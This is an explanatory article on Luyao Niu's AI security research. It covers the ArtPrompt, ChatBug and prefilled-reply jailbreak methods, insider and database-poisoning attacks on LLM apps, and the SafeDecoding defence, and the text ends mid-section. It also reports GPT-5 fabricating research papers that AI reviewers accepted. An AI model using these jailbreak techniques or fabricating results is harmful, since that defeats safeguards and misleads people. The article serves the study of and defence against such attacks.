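# Luyao Niu's research on jailbreaks, SafeDecoding and backdoors in language models

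## Luyao Niu's career and the basics of safety training and decoding

Luyao Niu is an engineer at the University of Washington in Seattle, where he holds the post of assistant teaching professor in electrical and computer engineering. He works on the security of AI systems, and since 2023 much of his work has been on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. Niu and his co-authors have found several ways around that training and have built defences that act while a model is writing its reply.

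### Career and earlier research

Niu earned a bachelor's degree from Xidian University in Xi'an in 2013, then a master's degree in 2015 and a doctorate in 2022 at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, under Andrew Clark. He then became a postdoctoral scholar in the University of Washington's Network Security Lab, advised by Radha Poovendran, whom the university names as the lab's founding director. The university's *Core Faculty* page lists Niu in his present post in an entry dated January 2025. He also teaches programming, signals, sensors and circuits at the university's Global Innovation Exchange.

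On his own page, Niu describes his aim as "trustworthy autonomy in adversarial environments" and divides it into safe AI, robust control and verification, and resilient cyber systems. That page and his joint papers are the only sources for his views on AI safety.

Most of his early research dealt with cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled systems such as drones, aircraft and power grids. In *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Niu and Clark (2019) modeled control as a Stackelberg game against an attacker who tampers with the commands. The attacker studies the controller's policy and then picks the most damaging response, but cannot see the results of random choices the controller makes along the way, so randomness helps. For example, if an attacker can block one side of an obstacle, a drone that always passes on the left will be blocked every time,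 while one that picks a side at random will get through half the time.

Niu and Clark tested their method on a simulated delivery drone, which had to visit three places in order, return home and never touch an obstacle. They computed the probability of success from eight starting points. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.90 for a policy designed with the attacker in mind, compared with 0.17 to 0.61 for one that ignored the attacker.

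In a later paper, *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*, Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022) studied controllers that crash when an attacker exploits them and then restart from a clean backup. An aircraft's inertia lets it fly briefly without correct commands. The paper penalizes the time the aircraft spends outside its normal range, or how far it strays, and requires the total penalty over each attack to stay within a budget. In a simulation of a Boeing 747, the software updated its commands 20 times a second, and crash and recovery took four updates. The attacker pushed the aircraft's yaw rate (how fast the nose swings sideways) past its limit from the second update to the fifth, for a penalty of 0.0038 against a budget of 0.02. Without a spare controller, recovery was slower and the penalty rose to 0.0104, still within budget. The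 proof holds only if there is a minimum gap between successful attacks.

The language-model papers resemble this work in two ways. They state in advance what the attacker can see and change, and their defences operate at run time, on the assumption that some attacks will get through earlier protections. Proofs are harder to carry over. An engineer can write down the equations of an aircraft and derive a bound from them, but nobody has comparable equations for what a language model will write, so the evidence for the later defences comes mainly from experiments.

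Niu had only recently turned to language models when he wrote his *Curriculum Vitae*, which dates from his postdoctoral years. Three of the 40 conference and workshop papers on it concern them. It also lists Fengqing Jiang and Zhangchen Xu as doctoral students he had mentored since 2022. The papers are joint work, and students usually come first in the author lists on *Luyao Niu*, his page in the ACL Anthology (an archive of research on language processing). Jiang is first author of ArtPrompt, an attack that spells out words in pictures made of typed characters. Xu is first author of SafeDecoding, a defence that changes how a model chooses the first words of its reply. Yuetai Li is first author of CleanGen, a defence against behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. Niu marks himself as an equal contributor on the workshop version of ArtPrompt.

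### How a language model chooses its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A separate procedure, decoding, picks one of them, adds it to the text and hands the longer text back to the model. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is therefore a product:

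P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the model assigns these invented probabilities to the first token of its reply: "I" 0.6, "Sure" 0.3 and "First" 0.1. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, so the reply begins with "I" and probably continues "can't help with that". Sampled decoding draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the reply begins with "Sure" 30% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

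The first token has a large effect on the response because every later token depends on it. If the response starts with "Sure", it will most likely continue with instructions for picking the lock.

Safety training changes these probabilities. According to Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots, and how to fix them*, chatbots learn before their release to refuse malicious prompts, a process researchers call safety alignment. In the lock example, "Sure" might have had a probability of 0.9 before this training and 0.3 after it. The training makes a refusal more likely without necessarily removing information about locks from the model. A jailbreak is an input that makes compliance more likely again.

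A model receives its instructions, the user's words and its own words as a single sequence of tokens, and a chat template marks who wrote what. The template puts a special token before the user's question and another after it, then a token that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. When a company hosts the model, its server normally adds these markers. People who run a downloaded model can write the whole sequence themselves, including the markers, and the ChatBug attack exploits the fixed format.

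How much an attacker can do also depends on access. An attacker with black-box access can send text and read the replies, as any chatbot user does, while one with white-box access has the model's internal weights. ArtPrompt needs only black-box access. When the model refuses the question about the lock, a black-box attacker sees only the refusal, but a white-box attacker can also see the 0.3 probability on "Sure" and calculate which changes to the prompt would raise it. Defenders often have more access than attackers, since whoever runs a model can usually read its probabilities and change them before decoding picks a token.

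### Two ways of scoring an attack

Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but they differ on what counts as a success. One fast method, which a program can run on thousands of replies in seconds, searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This method wrongly counts "Sure, first buy a lock" as a success, although the reply gives no help, and wrongly counts a reply as a failure if it opens with an apology and then gives full instructions.

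The other method gives the request and the reply to a second language model to judge the harm. In several papers Niu co-wrote, GPT-4 gives each reply a harmful score from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), and the researchers can report the average or the share of replies that reach a chosen score. This method detects a useless "Sure", but the result depends on the judge and the wording of its instructions, so two success rates are comparable only if the same method produced both.

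### Tampering between the user and the model

*Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early paper by the group on language models, shows how much a judge's assessments can differ from those of human readers. It studies services such as a shop's chatbot, where an application sits between the customer and the model. The application takes the customer's question, adds facts from its own database, sends the result to the model and passes the answer back. The user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak, and the paper assumes that both the user and the company providing the model are honest.

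Jiang and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker, an insider and an outsider. The insider is a dishonest developer or a hacker who has taken over the application, and can rewrite messages between the customer and the model in both directions. The outsider can only poison the database from which the application draws its facts. Both rely on the fact that the customer and the model never receive each other's original messages.

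The experiments used a shopping chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In one test, the insider tried three ways to make the answers favour one product over another: adding an instruction to the customer's question, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any question), and feeding the model's answer back to it with a request to slant it. The table gives the share of answers that showed the bias, first as counted by human readers and then as counted by GPT-3.5.

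| Insider's method | GPT-3.5 chatbot, human count | GPT-4 chatbot, human count | GPT-3.5 chatbot, model count | GPT-4 chatbot, model count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered question | 62% | 99% | 47% | 67% |
| Altered system prompt | 97% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Answer fed back | 83% | 80% | 68% | 53% |

The model judge undercounted every attack, once by 32 percentage points. Its results for toxic language matched the human readers' almost exactly, so a judge that is accurate on one kind of harm may do badly on a subtler one.

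The outsider did nearly as well as the insider at producing toxic answers. Mildly worded poison in the database worked on GPT-4 in 100% of cases, and openly toxic text worked in 88%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's restrictions catching some of the cruder wording. A malicious system prompt also made answers less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's score from an automatic judge fell from 0.81 with a neutral system prompt to 0.12 with the malicious one, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.70 to 0.27. GPT-4, the stronger model, may have scored lower because it is better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

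The proposed defence, Shield, is an extra service on the model provider's side that uses digital signatures. The customer's software signs the original question, and the application has to pass the signed copy along with its own version. Shield checks the signature, then has the language model compare the two texts to see whether the application has changed the meaning. If the model reports an attack, Shield sends on only the customer's question. Shield then compares the model's answer with the application's edited answer in the same way and signs whichever one it accepts. The customer's software checks that signature.

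With GPT-4, Shield detected 99% to 100% of the attacks in the bias and toxicity tests. With GPT-3.5, detection dropped to 71% for answers fed back and 86% for mild poison in the database. Without an attack, 94% of GPT-3.5's answers and all of GPT-4's still addressed the customer's question.

The cryptography guarantees less than these figures might suggest, because a valid signature proves only that the customer wrote the question. Shield relies on the language model to judge whether the application's additions are honest. The model has to read the attacker's text to judge it, so an attacker who knows about Shield could write text designed to mislead it. Even when detection works, the customer gets an answer without the shop's data.

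### BadScientist and the work of 2026

By 2026 the group was studying language models that evaluate other models' work. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper Niu co-authored that appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, tested whether an AI system could write fraudulent research papers that AI reviewers would accept. GPT-5 wrote the papers without running any experiments. It made up the data and used tactics such as claiming enormous improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison, adding decorative statistics or hiding a gap in a proof.

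Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores. To set a cutoff for acceptance, they ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A cutoff of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Papers above a looser cutoff of 6.667 had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

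Claiming enormous improvements worked best, with 82% of those papers passing the looser cutoff and 67% passing the stricter one. Choosing weak comparisons worked worst, at 49% and 32%. Using all the tactics together gave 69% and 52% and drew the most suspicion, with at least one reviewer raising an integrity concern in 51.7% of cases.

When o3 raised a concern about a paper that claimed enormous gains, it still gave the paper an accepting score a third of the time. o4-mini did so every time, but it flagged fewer than one in twenty of those papers, so its 100% rate is based on only a handful of cases.

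Jiang and colleagues also prove that averaging makes the panel more reliable. If M reviewers err independently, each with variance σ² on a scale from a to b, and a paper's expected score lies a distance γ from the cutoff, then the chance that the panel lands on the wrong side is at most

exp( −Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ) )

The bound shrinks quickly as M grows, but "wrong" here means different from the verdict the reviewers' expected scores would give. If all three models give the same fabricated result high scores, averaging their scores only makes the mistake more consistent.

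Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication helped little. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with at least one warning rose from 57.3% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter cutoff also rose, from 28% to 44%. The acceptance figures appear to pool real and fabricated papers, so the rise may not mean that more fabricated papers were accepted. The best reviewer, o3, classified 67% of the papers correctly but wrongly flagged 44.9% of the real ones. The other two classified between 45% and 56% correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

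No human reviewed the fabricated papers, so the 82% figure does not estimate how many a conference would accept. The reviewers read each paper once and could not run code or search the literature. All three models were also well behind the strongest available by the time of the 2026 conference. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this simple kind of automated review than about what current models could do with more tools and time.

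## ArtPrompt and ChatBug: inputs that safety training did not cover

Safety training mostly uses harmful requests written in ordinary sentences inside the model's usual chat template, but users can send other kinds of input. ArtPrompt replaces one word of a request with ASCII art of that word, and ChatBug alters the template around the request. In both cases, the model can often still answer, but it refuses much less reliably.

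### How well models read text art

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ArtPrompt*, argue that safety training overlooks ASCII art, or pictures made from text characters, because the training deals only with the meaning of ordinary text. A person can immediately read a word drawn in large letters made of asterisks, but a language model receives a long run of asterisks, spaces and line breaks and has to infer the shapes from their positions. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in August 2024. The figures below come from the February preprint, which was revised in June.

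They first built a benchmark, the Vision-in-Text Challenge (ViTC), to measure how well models read this kind of text. One part has 8,424 pictures of a single letter or digit in 234 fonts. The other has 8,000 pictures of sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts. GPT-4 did best, correctly identifying 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, identified between 1.01% and 10.04% of the single characters, depending on its size. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference.

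ViTC also gives partial credit for sequences. GPT-3.5 scored highest on that measure, with slightly over half the characters right, while GPT-4 got about 20%. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's score of roughly 14% on single characters, so the partial scores are weak evidence of reading ability.

### The ArtPrompt attack

An attacker using ArtPrompt finds the word most likely to trigger a refusal and replaces it with a text-art picture, leaving the rest of the request in plain English. A program can do all of this with only black-box access to the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the attack might work because the model may not recognize the dangerous word, or because it may focus so heavily on deciphering the picture that its safety training has less effect.

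They tested the attack on five models from 2023, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score of 5. The other attacks in the comparison included GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, and DeepInception hides the request in nested fictional scenes.

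| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | 54% | 10% | 4% | 46% | 18% | 26% |
| AutoDAN | 18% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 36% | 14% |
| PAIR | 38% | 30% | 0% | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| DeepInception | 16% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 14% | 22% |
| ArtPrompt, one font | 72% | 16% | 20% | 60% | 14% | 36% |
| ArtPrompt, any font | 78% | 32% | 52% | 76% | 20% | 52% |

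ArtPrompt's mean success rate of 52%, against 28% for the best rival, depends on letting the attacker use any font, which appears to give several chances at each request. With only the most successful font, the mean is 36%. Jiang and colleagues count the attack as a single iteration because the attacker can send all the versions at once. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ArtPerception*, a later paper on text-art attacks, put the maximum at 150 queries for one successful jailbreak.

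The success rate also depends on how success is measured. GPT-4 avoided the usual refusal phrases in 98% of its replies, but only 32% scored 5. The figures for Llama 2 were 68% and 20%. Many of the other replies were presumably confused, evasive or only mildly harmful.

Jiang and colleagues also tested three defences against the any-font version. A filter that rejects statistically unusual text left the attack's mean success rate at 50%, and splitting the input into different tokens left it at 52%. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model sees it worked best, with a mean of 39%. It cut success from 52% to 8% on Claude 2, but on Llama 2 success rose from 20% to 30%.

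### Is poor reading the cause?

Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models' poor recognition of text art. But a model that cannot recognize the word at all cannot identify what the request is about, so it should rarely produce a reply that earns the maximum harmful score. It might infer the word from the rest of the sentence, but then it has still identified the request.

One of their own experiments also suggests the opposite. When they arranged the characters vertically, the attack's mean success rate fell from 52% to 31%, and its rate on GPT-4 fell from 32% to 16%. They suspect that models find vertical text harder to read, which would mean that worse reading made the attack less effective. However, the preprint gives no reading scores for vertical text, and Yang and colleagues later found that two of the four models they tested read text art best when it was vertical.

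Comparing models does not show whether poor reading explains the attack's success. GPT-3.5 read single characters less well than GPT-4, and the attack succeeded against it far more often, which fits that explanation. But the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 read worst of all and was the hardest to attack. The models also had different safety training, which could easily outweigh any effect of reading.

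Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test by holding the model fixed. They tried eight ways of presenting text art to Llama 3 8B, measured how well the model read harmless words in each, and used the same eight in attacks. Attack success rose with reading accuracy, with a correlation of 0.72, or 0.81 with partial credit for nearly correct readings. Reading accuracy had no significant correlation with whether the model refused. Eight settings on one small model is not much data, but the pattern makes sense. A model has to read the word to give a harmful answer, while its refusals seem to depend on something else, perhaps whether the word appears in the typed form that safety training covered.

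The attack in *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fits this second explanation. It left the harmful request fully readable and presented it as part of a piece of text art on which the user wanted feedback. Across eleven open models, a classifier judged 62% of the replies harmful, compared with 42% when the same requests came directly. Because the requests were readable, poor reading cannot explain the difference. Gu and colleagues see it as a case of mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to unusual inputs but its refusals do not. The direct requests lacked some details that the framed ones contained, so the art may not account for all 20 points. Five automatic judges agreed that the framing raised the rate of harmful replies, but disagreed about how much.

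### Text art and newer models

Newer models read some kinds of text art better than others. In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 5,135 pictures of things such as aircraft and birds, with four possible answers for each. Given only the text, GPT-4o chose correctly about 75% of the time, GPT-5-mini 61% and GPT-3.5 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. Replies were limited to 50 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

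Words drawn in text art are harder for models to interpret when the characters that form them have their own meaning. In *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025) drew 100 negative words in text art, turned them into images and had models judge their emotional tone. GPT-4o was always right when the words were made of solid blocks or simple symbols, right only 4% of the time when they were made of random letters, and never right when the characters spelled out positive words. Its average accuracy across seven kinds of characters was 50%.

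*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested models on 500 random strings of 7 to 15 characters, generated as possible puzzles for telling humans from bots. None of the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got a single string exactly right, either as text or as an image. This task is much harder than ViTC, whose longest sequences have four characters, and harder than reading one drawn word in an English sentence, where the context helps.

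Whether ArtPrompt still works depends on the model. Yang and colleagues repeated it on four open models from 2024 with 160 harmful requests, again counting only replies with the maximum harmful score. Its mean success rate was 23%, compared with 13% for direct requests. ArtPrompt raised the success rate from 2% to 11% on Llama 3 8B but lowered it slightly on Mistral 7B, from 45% to 42.5%.

Their own attack, which first tests which kind of text art a model reads best, had a success rate of 41% on GPT-4o, 25% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 61% on DeepSeek-V3. They give no rate for direct requests on these three models, so it is unclear how much the art contributed. An external content filter from Microsoft reduced the rates to 25%, 10% and 36%.

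Size alone does not seem to protect models. Gu and colleagues tested models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones gave harmful responses to framed requests more often. None of these attack studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may have been trained on such inputs.

### ChatBug: breaking the chat template

ArtPrompt stays inside the part of the template reserved for the user's message. *ChatBug*, by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (AAAI 2025), examines what happens when the user goes outside that part. It starts from the premise that users don't have to follow the template the model is trained to follow, and it describes two forms of attack.

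In a format mismatch attack, the user leaves out the special tokens that mark who is speaking, or replaces them with tokens from another chat template. In a message overflow attack, the user's text extends into the model's turn and supplies the first words of a compliant reply. The model then continues from those words as if it had generated them.

The effect of an overflow follows from the way a model assigns probabilities. Let x be the request, s the opening words of a reply and r the rest. Then

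P(s, r | x) = P(s | x) · P(r | x, s)

In the earlier example of the lock, safety training cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.9 to 0.3. If the user writes "Sure" into the model's turn, only P(r | x, s) matters. Any protection then depends on the model refusing after it has apparently agreed, but safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens.

Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on all 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified as harmful. The stock opening was the same short phrase of agreement for every request. An uncensored model wrote five tailored openings for each request.

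| Model | Direct request | No template markers | Stock opening | Tailored openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not possible | 83.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not possible | 8.5% | 80.0% |
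| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not possible | 24.2% | 48.1% |

Llama 3 and Claude 3 produced no harmful replies to direct requests, but the strongest attack succeeded 94.1% of the time on Llama 3 and 48.1% on Claude 3. A perfect score on direct requests therefore poorly predicts how a model behaves once its reply has begun badly. Llama 3 also did much worse than its predecessor, Llama 2.

Swapping in another developer's template had less effect than removing the markers altogether. On Llama 3, the swap worked at most 1.5% of the time, so that model's refusals do not depend on its exact markers. But on GPT-3.5, it produced harmful replies in 77.7% of cases.

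The group also combined ChatBug with ArtPrompt on Llama 2. ArtPrompt alone got past the refusal-phrase check 73.1% of the time, but Llama Guard 2 classified only 5.77% of the replies as harmful. Removing the template markers from the ArtPrompt inputs raised the harmful share to 94.0%, while removing them from direct requests gave only 12.7%. The 94.0% figure is surprising because Llama 2 could read only about 1% of the single characters in ViTC. The model may have guessed the hidden words, or it may have written something harmful that did not answer the original request, which Llama Guard 2's harmfulness rating alone cannot rule out.

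### Countermeasures and their cost

Jiang and colleagues tested three countermeasures on Vicuna, an open model with relatively weak safety training. Self-Reminder adds a standing instruction to behave responsibly. SafeDecoding, the group's own defence, adjusts how the model chooses the first words of a reply. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks. The last column gives the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following where higher scores are better. The other figures again come from Llama Guard 2.

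| Countermeasure | No markers | Swapped template | Stock opening | Tailored opening | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 16.3% | 2.7% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 83.7% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.02 |

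SafeDecoding did well against the swapped template and failed against the other attacks. It failed against the overflow attacks because the user has already written the words it would have changed. For the attack with missing markers, the two scoring methods gave opposite results. With SafeDecoding, the share of replies without a refusal phrase fell from 90.6% to 75.4%, but the share judged harmful rose from 40.4% to 55.0%.

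Twenty passes of adversarial training nearly eliminated the attacks but lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant loss and compare it to the gap between the largest and smallest versions of Llama 2. The trade looks better beside the SafeDecoding results in their own table, because SafeDecoding lowered the score more and protected less. A bigger concern is that they trained on 60% of a set of attack examples and tested on the other 40%, so the results measure how well the training works against attacks of the same kind. An attacker could look for a new way to break the template. MT-Bench also does not measure whether the model has started to refuse harmless questions.

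A filter on the finished reply would not depend on where the reply began. Jiang and colleagues consider such filters effective but say companies use them less often because they add delay and sometimes block harmless text.

### Safety decisions in the template region

Independent work by Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggests why the template matters so much. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, they studied the fixed tokens between the user's request and the first word of the reply. They found that a range of safety-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered at these positions when deciding whether to refuse, which they call template-anchored safety alignment.

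This fits ChatBug's results well. If the model normally decides whether to refuse in the template region, removing that region would weaken refusal, and a reply already under way would be past the point of decision. But Leong and colleagues also link reliance on the template to ordinary jailbreaks, which leave the template intact. Attackers may only need to disturb the information that reaches it. In their experiments, making safety less dependent on the template made models more resistant, which they regard as a promising direction rather than a finished defence.

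The company hosting a model also affects how far an attacker can exploit the template. When Jiang and colleagues ran their tests, the interfaces for Gemini and Claude did not let users remove the markers, but they did let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Some programmers use this feature for harmless purposes, such as starting a reply in a particular format. A provider can block this attack without retraining the model by rejecting requests that contain a partly written reply. It is unclear how many providers still accept such requests in late 2026. People who run a downloaded model control the entire sequence of tokens, so protection has to come from the model's training.

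## SafeDecoding: changing how the first words of a reply are chosen

Whoever hosts a language model controls its decoding as well as its chat template. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this control to restore refusals that a jailbreak had suppressed. Niu is the third of six authors on the paper, which was presented at the ACL conference in August 2024. The method protects only hosted models, since someone who runs a downloaded model can switch it off.

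### Refusals that remain under attack

SafeDecoding is based on how jailbreaks affect the probabilities of a reply's first tokens. When Xu and colleagues attacked Vicuna 7B with GCG, "Sure" became by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the most likely. After also analysing AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception, the researchers concluded that jailbreaks succeed because compliant openings are more likely than refusals, which remain possible.

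A defender could therefore restore the refusal by raising some probabilities and lowering others. It is hard to know which ones to change, because nobody can list in advance every opening an attacker might want. SafeDecoding identifies them by comparing the model with a second copy that is more likely to refuse.

### Choosing the first two tokens

Xu and colleagues built this second copy, the expert model, by fine-tuning on refusals from the model they wanted to protect. They collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud and weapons, and sampled two replies to each from that model. They kept only the replies that GPT-4 recognized as refusals, which gave at most 72 examples. Fine-tuning on so few examples takes under a minute. They used the model's own refusals because another model's wording could shift the expert's preferences so far that the two models would agree on few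 sensible tokens.

When a user sends a request, the software gives it to both models and compares their lists of the most probable next tokens. It extends both lists at the same rate until they have at least c tokens in common, and only these shared tokens remain as candidates. Each candidate x then gets a score:

score(x) = p(x) + α · (p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's. The score equals p when α = 0 and p′ when α = 1. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which moves the score well past p′, and c = 5.

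Suppose c = 3 and the two models assign these invented probabilities to the first token of a reply to a jailbreak:

| Token | Original model | Expert model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 |
| "I" | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1.41 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The same three tokens rank highest in both lists, so they are the candidates. Greedy decoding picks the one with the highest score, so the reply begins with "I" instead of "Sure".

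Because α is large, SafeDecoding can still produce a refusal when the jailbreak has partly worked on the expert. If the expert gave "Sure" a probability of 0.50 and "I" 0.40, it would comply when run alone. But SafeDecoding would score "Sure" at −0.10 and "I" at 0.96, because the formula gives more weight to the change in probability between the models than to the expert's probabilities themselves.

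Xu and colleagues write that they normalize the scores to add up to one, but they do not explain how they handle negative scores. Dividing by the total would leave "Sure" with a negative value, which cannot be a probability. This matters for sampling but not for greedy decoding, which depends only on the order of the scores. One standard solution, the softmax function, replaces each score s with eˢ before dividing by the total. In the example this gives "I" 0.62, "Sorry" 0.34 and "Sure" 0.04, so about one reply in 25 would still begin with "Sure". Setting negative scores to zero would prevent replies from beginning with "Sure".

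SafeDecoding repeats the procedure for the second token and then returns to normal decoding with the original model alone. Using the procedure for the whole reply would slow the model down and could make it too cautious with harmless requests. Xu and colleagues applied it to the first two tokens (m = 2) because earlier work on GCG had shown that an agreeable opening is usually enough to produce a harmful reply.

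### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

The main tests used greedy decoding and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no common refusal phrase. The table shows Vicuna's results on these tests and on MT-Bench, which measures general helpfulness.

| Test | No defence | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 4% |
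| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |

The expert alone stopped most attacks but also refused harmless requests, which roughly halved its MT-Bench score. SafeDecoding kept nearly all of Vicuna's helpfulness, probably because the original model writes everything after the second token and can still turn an opening such as "I" into a useful answer. SafeDecoding took 7% longer to generate each token.

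Llama 2 already resisted most of the attacks. SafeDecoding cut the success rate of GCG from 32% to 0% and of PAIR from 18% to 4%, but it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.07. A rival method that puts an example of a refusal in the prompt cut the success rate of all six jailbreaks to 0% on Llama 2, but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.96. The same method hardly worked on Vicuna, where DeepInception still succeeded every time.

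### Refusals that do not last

SafeDecoding did much worse on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training. The DeepInception attack succeeded 100% of the time with or without the defence, and the average harmful score rose from 3.04 to 3.60 with it. Even for direct requests from AdvBench, the success rate fell only from 90% to 66%. Xu and colleagues had to instruct Dolphin to refuse to get any refusals for training the expert. After the first two tokens, Dolphin writes the rest of the reply on its own, and it has little tendency to complete a refusal that SafeDecoding has started.

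Other models can also reverse a refusal. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 replies (12%) the model first rejected a harmful request and then complied, though they call such cases rare. A search for refusal phrases counts these replies as refusals, which may explain the results for Guanaco, another open model. There, DeepInception's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but its harmful score fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. The two measures agreed much better on Vicuna, where harmful scores for the six jailbreaks were between 1.08 and 1.44.

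All five models had about 7 billion parameters, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and propose choosing α and m at random for each reply, but they leave testing this to future research. The idea resembles Niu's earlier work on drones, where an attacker could not plan around a random choice.

The formula suggests a limit to how much random settings could help. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes "Sure" equally likely in both models, p′ − p is zero and the score stays at p for any value of α. Such a prompt has to work against the expert as well as the original model, which is harder, but PAIR succeeded against Vicuna's expert 18% of the time without targeting it.

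### Why the first tokens matter so much

Later research helps explain both why SafeDecoding works and why its refusals sometimes collapse. At the ICLR conference in 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared a safety-trained model's probabilities with those of the untrained model at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

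D = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p is the trained model's probability for a token and q is the untrained model's. D is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that the divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens and drops sharply afterwards. They give three reasons. First, people usually put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Second, training methods penalize large changes to the model, which favours changing only a few positions. Third, changing the opening is often enough to change the whole reply.

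In their tests, Llama 2's refusals of harmful AdvBench queries always began with the token "I", and 96% began "I cannot fulfill". When the model was under GCG attack with SafeDecoding on, its first token was again always "I", followed by one of its usual refusals. So changing two tokens can set off a refusal that a well-trained model has already learned to complete.

Gu and colleagues used this to design a simpler defence, D-STT, which needs no expert while the model is running. It records the first tokens of a sample of refusals and begins every reply with one of them, drawn according to how often each occurred. Llama 2's replies therefore start with "I", and the model writes the rest normally. Because "I" can also begin a helpful answer, the defence should have little effect on answers to harmless requests.

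SafeDecoding is weak when the user has already written the opening of the reply, as ChatBug's overflow attacks showed. It still adjusts the next two tokens, but by then the expert model probably also favors continuing the harmful text. The expert's training examples contained refusals from the start of a reply, but none that broke off a harmful answer halfway.

### A defence for replies that start badly

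*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) tested this weakness directly and introduced a defence against it, SSD. The researchers gave each model the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. With 10 tokens, SafeDecoding lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna only from 68.2% to 64.5%, and hardly changed it on Llama 2.

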